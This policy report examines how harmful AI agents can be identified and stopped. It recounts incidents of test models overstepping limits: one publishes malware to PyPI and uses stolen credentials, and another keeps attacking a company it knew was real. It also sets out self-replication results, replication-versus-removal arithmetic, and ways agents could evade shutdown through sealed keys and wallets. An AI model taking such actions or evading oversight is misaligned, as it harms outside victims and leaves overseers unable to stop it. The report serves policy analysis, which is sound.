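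Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the test as an exercise in breaking into a fictional company. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. The model thought PyPI, a public registry of Python software, was part of the simulation and decided to publish a malicious package there.

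The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get an email address. It couldn't find a free phone service, and every way it tried to get money for a number failed. Finally it found a free email provider that didn't ask for a number and that PyPI didn't block, so it opened the account and uploaded the package.

PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Before its removal, the package sent the model working credentials for that company, where the model had never opened an account. The model used them to get further into the company's systems.

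Anthropic found this incident and two others by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued after recognising that the company was real. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

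The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic identified all three on 24 July, so at least one went unnoticed for roughly three to four months. Corgea (2026), a software security company, identifies a package uploaded on 14 June as probably the one from the Mythos 5 run, which would mean it went unnoticed for about 40 days. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not detected anything themselves.

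Payment was the only obstacle Mythos 5 never got past. The phone check held it up only because a phone number cost money. The check also failed to protect PyPI, which accepted email addresses from another provider that didn't require a phone number. A check at one company does little if the agent can use another company that doesn't have it.

One run can't show how often such checks stop an agent. Nobody had given this model any money, whereas many operators give their agents a card or a wallet. The model also believed it was in a simulation, and might have behaved differently if it had known the accounts were real. Nobody was trying to keep it out, as a company would after closing an agent's previous account. Anthropic doesn't report how long the search for an email address took, so the run gives no estimate of replacement time.

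### The price of a fake account

Many online services send a code by text message to check that a new user has a phone. Sellers with large banks of SIM cards will receive the code on the user's behalf for a fee. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* presents an index of these fees for more than 500 services. The averages below are for the year to July 2025.

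| Country of the phone number | Average price per verification | Price of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 |

Some purchased phone numbers fail to verify an account. In attempts to verify US Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. If a buyer paid the average US price for every attempt, including failures, each working account would cost about $1.24 from the first seller and less than $0.29 from the second.

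Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, calls the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). They are trivial for anyone with a budget. An operator who gave an agent $20 would cover about 75 verifications at the US average, so only a much higher price would hinder an agent with a backer. An agent with no money can't pay even eight cents, and it usually can't get a bank account or card without somebody's identity, so any charge is an obstacle for an agent like Mythos 5 in its test.

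Higher prices can still discourage an operator who wants a profit. If a spam account earns $2 before the service closes it, a replacement is worth buying at $0.26 but not at $4.93. Closing accounts sooner has a similar effect, because each one earns less. An operator with a political aim may pay either price.

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules, and suggest regulating SIM cards elsewhere. But rules in one country may only shift sales to numbers from other countries. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers but kept selling foreign ones. These often work just as well, since few Facebook users would notice where an account was registered. WhatsApp and Telegram show the phone number, so a buyer who wants to pass as a local needs a local one. This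 may help explain why verifications for those two apps cost more, at $1.02 and $0.89 on average.

### Identity checks at AI developers and cloud companies

An operator who loses a model account or a server has to either pass another company's checks on new customers or get an account that has already passed them. Some of these checks are harder to pass than others.

| What the company asks for | Agent with no money or human help | Operator with a modest budget |
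|---|---|---|
| Email address | Rarely stops it | Rarely stops them |
| Phone number | Can stop it if every suitable company asks for one | Costs cents or a few dollars |
| Payment card | Stops it unless it steals one | Rarely stops them, but leaves a record |
| Identity document | Usually stops it | Exposes them, or makes them find an account in another name |
| Proof that the customer is a suitable organisation | Stops it | Slow and difficult to pass again |

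Anthropic used the strictest kind of check for Mythos 5, limiting it to vetted cyber defenders and critical infrastructure operators, The Hacker News reports. It released Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, to the public, according to the same report. An agent's operator who lost access to Mythos 5 would have had trouble getting it back, but could have signed up for Fable 5 or another company's model. Vetting customers did not prevent the PyPI incident, because Anthropic itself was having the model tested.

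Checking a customer's identity when they open an account doesn't show who uses it later. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes websites that advertise ready-made accounts, including cloud accounts and social media accounts that have already passed China's national identity check. One site lists advertising accounts for between £5 and €300. An advert doesn't prove that the account works or will last, but companies would be unwise to rely on a single check at sign-up. They could check again when someone changes an account's payment details or suddenly uses it to rent far more computing power, although this would inconvenience some honest customers.

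In controlled tests, AI systems have become better at obtaining computing resources and passing identity checks, according to findings from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, that BABL AI summarises in *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*.

Stricter checks on new customers don't prevent the use of leaked or stolen credentials, like those that OpenAI's agents and Storm-2139 used. If a company makes its accounts hard to open but is slow to revoke leaked credentials, theft becomes the easier way to get access.

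### Agents that pay their own bills

An agent could avoid many of these checks by running a published model and paying with its own cryptocurrency. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of independence.

| Level | What the agent can do | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools, with accounts and money from its operator | Shutting down its program or revoking its credentials |
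| 2 | Earn enough to cover its costs | Shutting down its host or closing the account it depends on |
| 3 | Also copy itself to new machines | Shutting down copies faster than it makes them |
| 4 | Also change its own code and methods | Keeping up with its changes as well as its copies |

An agent reaches the second level when:

*expected revenue ≥ cost of model + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts*

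It is hard for an agent to earn enough to pay for its own computing. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), renting a processor that can run a capable small model costs $1–2 an hour, which comes to $168–336 a week. Qu and colleagues cite one person's report of an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing over 2,000 blog posts. Even if that income continued, it might not cover the processor. They also cite a 2025 test in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to an acceptable standard. Agents have improved a great deal since, so they could probably earn more now than that result suggests. An agent willing to commit fraud might find it easier still to cover its costs.

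A wallet alone doesn't make an agent independent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey of the field, points out that whoever runs the agent's servers or model can still shut them down. An agent at the second level might have a million dollars but be unable to spend any of it because its only server is off.

If an agent and its copies all use a wallet that the developer controls, the developer can stop them all from paying for anything by withdrawing the money. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer arrangements that pay them a share, at least at first. Copies with separate wallets would be harder to stop, but would earn the developer nothing.

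### Can an agent copy itself faster than people can remove it?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) that an agent able to acquire its own resources might multiply across many hidden groups of machines, and that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut them all down. METR still gave priority to testing broader abilities, such as adapting to new problems, over a specific threshold for replication.

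AISI's RepliBench, published in 2025, divided replication into four parts: obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, installing them on a computer and staying in operation. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given ten attempts per task, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. But the benchmark scored each task separately, and an agent that passes each of ten steps 90% of the time, without retries, completes all ten only 35% of the time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that models' replication skills were improving only in controlled, simplified environments.

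Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, then tested the whole process by instructing each model to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its agent program there, and get the copy running. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Model doing the work | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
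| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with published weights | – | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of a Qwen model. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself, and in a separate demonstration it spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

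According to Qu and colleagues, an agent survives attempts to remove it if it makes new copies faster than people remove them. If each copy tries to replicate once an hour and succeeds a third of the time, it makes a new copy every three hours on average, so people would have to remove each copy within about three hours to keep the number from growing. At a success rate of 6%, which was a larger Qwen model's rate by the third link in a chain, they would have about 17 hours. Companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder, according to a figure cited by Air and colleagues.

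The calculation assumes an endless supply of easy targets, which is the main reason to doubt that the results apply to the real internet. The researchers gave each agent the address of a server with one known kind of flaw, no defences and credentials stored where a real company would rarely leave them. The server also needed an expensive processor with enough memory to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable machines of that kind would be the main obstacle in practice. On the other hand, they made no special effort to improve the agents' performance, and developers have since released stronger models.

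*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, rates the evidence on replication as speculative and conflicting. It weighs RepliBench against an earlier experiment that gave the model direct access to the target machine. Neither shows an agent sustaining itself while it obtains resources and avoids detection. The Palisade results don't show this either, but they are stronger evidence because those agents had to break in first and some copies made further copies.

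An agent that can replicate won't necessarily try to. According to Air and colleagues, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even as success on its replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But a malicious operator could tell an agent to replicate.

### When sealed hardware holds the keys

Some developers deliberately give up control of their agents. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed 13 people who work on such agents, analysed ten recorded talks, and found that the main motive was trust. People who give an agent money want to know that its developer can't take the money.

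The agent's program runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that neither the operating system nor the machine's administrator can read or alter. The program creates its wallet key there and signs payments without the key leaving. It can keep its passwords there too, and one developer said his team couldn't get into its own agent's email or Twitter account. The processor also produces a cryptographic proof of which program is running, so outsiders can check that the developer hasn't replaced it.

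Nobody can revoke the wallet key, because a blockchain accepts any payment with a valid signature and no company issued the key. But a company can still reject a credential it issued, even if the agent has sealed it. An API provider can cancel a key in its own records without touching the copy in the agent's sealed area, and a mail company can close the agent's account without knowing the password.

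The sealed area protects the program's secrets but doesn't keep the machine switched on, so Hu and colleagues go too far when they describe such agents as beyond any higher power's ability to shut down. The harder problem, which one interviewee raised, is proving that an agent has stopped for good and won't restart on another machine.

Developers can also build in a way to stop the agent. The team behind Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue their own tokens and create new agents, added a switch that stops an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. Because the switch depends only on token value, it won't stop a harmful agent whose token holds its value. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes a more useful arrangement at Turnkey, a company that manages keys for developers. Turnkey also seals keys in hardware, but the agent has to request each signature,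 and rules determine whether it gets one. Whoever controls the rules can stop the agent from paying without seeing the key.

### What a self-run agent still needs from others

Even an agent with its own model, wallet and sealed keys depends on other people's systems. One developer told Hu and colleagues that most of today's agents would collapse without their data feeds or API access.

| What it needs | Who can withhold it | How hard it is to replace |
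|---|---|---|
| A powered, connected machine | The machine's owner, the cloud company or the internet provider | Easy if it has money and a copy of its program and keys elsewhere |
| A model | Nobody, once it has the weights | It can download published weights again |
| Data feeds and online services | Each service | Depends on how many others offer the same thing |
| Email and social media accounts | The companies that run them | Often cheap, but it loses its followers and contacts |
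| Income | Customers and the platforms where it finds them | Slow if it depends on a reputation |
| Money it has already earned | The issuer, if it holds stablecoins | It has to earn the money again |

A machine to run on is the only thing every agent needs all the time. Replacing it may become easier, because some networks now rent out volunteers' computers for cryptocurrency without a central company approving customers. An agent that sells something could suffer more lasting damage from losing its platform than from losing a server, since it can rent another server in minutes but may need months to win back customers.

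Running out of money may only pause an agent. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, imagine agents that outlive their owners on a blockchain. When an agent cannot pay for its next transaction, it stops, but anyone can revive it by sending money to its wallet, even decades later. To control such agents, they suggest that websites delist them, stablecoin issuers freeze their money and data providers refuse to serve them. Those companies would have to keep this up for as long as a working copy of the agent existed.

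## Who may order a stop, and what happens when the order is wrong

A company can often cut off an agent on its own authority. Hugging Face revoked credentials in July 2026 without asking a court, and Anthropic did not need a court's permission to ban the accounts in the espionage campaign. Courts and governments can make an unwilling company act, but they need a legal basis.

| Who decides | What they can cut off | What they need first | Main weakness |
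|---|---|---|---|
| A company under its own terms | Its own accounts, keys and tokens | A ground in its contract with the customer, which may be very broad | Affects only its own service |
| A court | Domains, servers and assets | A prosecutor or harmed company with evidence | Limited power abroad |
| A financial authority | A listed party's money, and services from companies in its country | A person, entity or property to name | Slow to prepare |
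| A minister or agency with emergency powers | Under current proposals, AI models or data centres | An incident that meets a legal definition | May cut off many innocent users |

### Orders against something that isn't a person

Sanctions and seizure laws apply to people, organisations and property. An agent isn't a legal person, and it may be unclear whose property it is. It might combine a model that one company published, a program that volunteers wrote and money from strangers. Its operator may deny running it or be a company that no longer exists. A US appeals court has held that nobody owned Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts.

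Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, call the wider problem the "legal attribution gap". Login standards can show that an agent has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly gave that permission.

Not knowing who owns an agent is a bigger obstacle to getting compensation for the harm than to stopping the agent. A court can order a hosting company to close an account without knowing who runs the account, as Google's case against the unnamed BadBox operators shows. But if no owner comes forward, there may be nobody to contest a mistaken order, even if customers depend on the agent.

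When the operator is a known company, courts can use ordinary legal proceedings against it. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026, partly over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

### Giving revocation legal effect

Revoking an agent's credentials may not end its operator's legal responsibility. Under common law, someone who has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to a third party who deals with it in good faith, unaware that the authority has ended. The rule comes from cases about human agents. If it applies to AI, a photographer could revoke her agent's authority at 10:00 and still have to pay for an order that a print lab accepted from it at 10:05.

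Blycha and colleagues propose making revocation a legal act as well as a technical one. A registry would link each agent to a responsible person and to contracts that software can enforce:

1. The contract states in advance which events end or narrow the agent's authority.
2. When one of them occurs, the system revokes the authority and every credential that came from it, including those of sub-agents.
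3. Checkpoints at other companies refuse requests that use those credentials.
4. A log records when the legal authority ended and when the agent actually stopped.

The contract can also treat the lab as notified once the registry records the revocation, and specify who pays for anything that happens before then. This could settle many disputes between companies that deal with each other regularly. The contract would not bind outsiders without new legislation, and an unregistered agent could still deal with companies that don't check the registry. The researchers list testing the system among their open questions.

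### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 in the US House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. A company falls under the bill if it meets three conditions:

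- It operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
- It offers that technology to others, for example through an API.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The department would update these definitions every year. Covered companies would have to be able to stop running a model, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it.

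The Secretary could issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and only after finding that one of these incidents had occurred outside testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
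- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The loss-of-control definition has no minimum level of harm, so a single agent that follows hidden instructions in an email might meet it. The order would have to be proportionate, however, so suspending one account might be justified, but not suspending a model with millions of users. The bill also doesn't specify whether the operator's or the developer's intention counts, so it is unclear whether the definition covers an agent that steals on its operator's instructions.

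A company that receives an order must carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and notify users where it can. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider but must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't respond to the request within five days, it is treated as refused. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Fines run up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

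*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to two incidents, but the bill's text fits neither well. One is the attack on Hugging Face. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. Lawyers could argue that the agents were no longer in a test once they escaped, but OpenAI had never offered customers the research model behind most of the attack.

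In the other incident, the US government used export law in June 2026 to restrict two Anthropic models after researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. That discovery alone is not a covered incident, and the Secretary could not issue an order just because an incident seemed likely.

The bill targets large developers and might also cover cloud companies that resell their models. It gives the department no power to make a bank freeze money, a stablecoin issuer block an address or an identity provider revoke a login. A bank could fall under the bill if it earned $500 million from a service built on a covered model, but the department could then stop only the AI service. If a harmful agent were using a covered model, the department might get its model account suspended, but somebody else would have to deal with its wallet, logins and domain. The bill would not cover an operator privately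 running a published model.

DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) objects that the government would still depend on profit-driven companies to cooperate. The bill's audits and fines should make companies more willing to obey, but they can't help a company that has lost the ability to stop its model.

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January. If Congress doesn't, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

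### A British power over data centres

Sobel (2026), in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, drafted an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would create a power over data centres rather than AI developers. British MPs from several parties supported it.

| | US bill | British amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have to obey | A company that passes the cost and revenue tests | A data centre operator |
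| What justifies an order | A covered incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI contributed to a compromise of computer systems that poses a catastrophic risk |
| What the government could stop | An account, a model or a whole AI system | An AI system or a whole data centre |
| Report to the legislature | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days |
| Compensation | None | The High Court could order it in some cases |

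The British test is better suited to prevention, because ministers could act on a catastrophic risk before the worst harm occurred. But shutting down a data centre could also cut off every unrelated business that uses it. As drafted, the compensation provision applies when ministers step in because they believe an operator is breaking the rules, but not when they issue the original shutdown order. An operator that immediately obeyed a mistaken order would therefore have no claim under this provision, while one that ministers had to force to comply might.

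Members of the House of Lords also called for emergency shutdown powers (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the idea on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). The government's reason was that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

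That is a good objection to relying on the power against an attack from abroad. The objection is much weaker if the dangerous system runs in a British data centre or controls a British power station, because a local shutdown could then stop the harm.

Ministers were meanwhile considering narrower powers. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a government amendment of 19 October as a way to understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats. The opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) warns that a new government clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the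 world and penalise those that refused, and that Parliament would have little time to examine the clause.

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, is more modest. Blycha and colleagues note that it requires companies deploying AI to explain their risk controls and incident handling on request. Those explanations could help officials learn whom to call in an emergency, but they wouldn't stop an agent by themselves.

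### How long to spend deciding

A legal power is of little use if the harm is over before officials decide whether to use it. The US bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident, which is more than three times as long as the whole intrusion at Hugging Face lasted.

Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree in advance on what counts as a loss of control and how to detect it, and that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. They also suggest that governments consider mandatory incident reporting and protect whistleblowers at AI companies. The US bill would define loss of control and set a reporting rule, but it would not require exercises or protect whistleblowers. Sobel's amendment would require regular exercises and a secure channel for sending orders.

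Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI now pauses agents by default if responders don't clear an alert within 30 minutes. On 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, this rule would have stopped them about five hours sooner.

Even in half an hour, the agents could have taken about 160 actions at the pace of the busiest day at Hugging Face. The automatic shutdown that OpenAI is working on would remove the wait, but then a person could not catch a false alarm before the shutdown.

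The 30 minutes also start only when there is an alert. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks over ten trials, half were never caught and only eight were caught every time.

Whether to pause an uncertain case depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the agent is harmful, *H* the harm it would do in an hour if it is, and *C* the cost of an hour's pause if it isn't. Pausing is the better choice on average if:

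*p × H > (1 − p) × C*, or equivalently *p > C ÷ (C + H)*

The figures below are invented.

| Agent | Harm per hour if harmful (*H*) | Cost per hour of a mistaken pause (*C*) | Pause if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer's print agent | $100 | $10 | 9% |
| Agent with administrator access at a software company | $50,000 | $1,000 | 2% |
| Agent that schedules a hospital's operations | $5,000 | $20,000 | 80% |

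When harmful accounts are rare, even an accurate test may leave only a 1% chance that a flagged account is harmful, which is too low to justify pausing any of these agents. If the hospital kept a backup scheduling system that reduced the cost of a mistaken pause to $500 an hour, the threshold for pausing its agent would fall from 80% to 9%. Under the US bill, the department would have to consider requiring companies to be able to switch to a backup or an earlier version.

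Governments may find it harder than companies to automate the decision to stop an agent. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), which Blycha and colleagues cite, a majority of an Australian federal court held that a computer-generated letter did not record a decision, because no authorised officer had gone through the mental process of reaching one. An automatic government stop order might be challenged in Australia on the same ground.

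### Mistaken, excessive and malicious orders

The export controls on Anthropic show how a limited order can cut off every user. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that the Commerce Department restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only for foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. Officials may have had good reason for concern, but they chose a restriction that the company couldn't apply to foreign nationals alone.

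A small business could lose customers if it went a few days without a model, and the harm to a hospital or power company could be much worse. Under the US bill, the department must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. The bill has no such requirement for emergency orders, although they must be proportionate. Only the company that receives an order can use the bill's appeal procedure, so a customer who loses access would have to rely on that company to object.

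**Political misuse.** The US bill would let the Secretary act without a judge's approval. The Secretary would have to consult other officials but would not need their agreement. After an incident, the Secretary could order the suspension of particular accounts, including some the Secretary had identified as likely to break the law or the service's terms. A government could abuse this power to silence critics, though it would have to defend the order as proportionate if the company appealed. Companies' nonpublic submissions would also be exempt from freedom of information requests.

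Secrecy would make abuse harder to detect. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes a British proposal from August 2026 that would let ministers order companies in critical sectors to stop using a supplier's products. Ministers would have to announce that they had issued an order, but not name the supplier or send it a copy, so the supplier might not know there was an order to challenge.

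**Malicious reports.** A rival could accuse the photographer's agent of fraud just before her busiest weekend. If the print lab suspended every reported agent, the rival could accuse hers again whenever the lab restored her account. Requiring evidence and a verified name would discourage false reports but could also delay a real victim's report.

Automated systems can repeat a mistake many times before anyone corrects it. Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system in Michigan wrongly accused people of unemployment insurance fraud. A $20 million settlement came only in 2022. The case shows how long people can wait for redress after an automated accusation, although it did not involve AI agents.

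### Safeguards and the objections to them

| Safeguard | What it would do | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Short automatic hold, then review | Stops the agent at once, but ends unless a person confirms it | False alarms interrupt honest users, and a harmful agent may resume if reviewers are slow |
| Approval by two people | Makes it harder for one mistaken or dishonest person to cut somebody off | Adds delay, and the second person may simply agree |
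| Notice with reasons | Lets the user correct a mistake | Warns a harmful operator |
| Compensation | Helps people recover from a wrongful order | May make companies and officials too reluctant to act |
| Narrow orders first | Limits the harm to innocent users | The agent may have other accounts |

Several of these objections have practical answers. Notice can go out immediately after the cut-off takes effect, when a warning is less useful to the operator. One approver can impose a hold alone, and a second can be required to extend it, so the extra check doesn't delay the initial stop. But Blycha and colleagues warn that people who review too many cases tire and start approving by reflex, and suggest recording each approval under a named person.

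Operators can carry out a narrow order only if their tools can stop some activity without stopping the rest. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. Anthropic would not have had to suspend everybody if it had been able to separate the users covered by the export controls.

If companies had to compensate customers for every mistaken hold, they might wait for near certainty before acting, but if they never had to, harmless customers would bear all the losses. A reasonable compromise would be to protect companies from claims over short holds made in good faith, but require them to pay if they ignored clear evidence of a mistake or failed to review the hold on time. When a government orders the cut-off, it should cover innocent users' losses, since the company had no choice.

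For most commercial agents, a hold of perhaps an hour on one account would be a sensible first step, and extending it should require a person's approval. A hospital or power company needs a different arrangement, because even an hour's interruption could be dangerous. It should agree beforehand with its suppliers on who can authorise a stop and how to switch to a backup.
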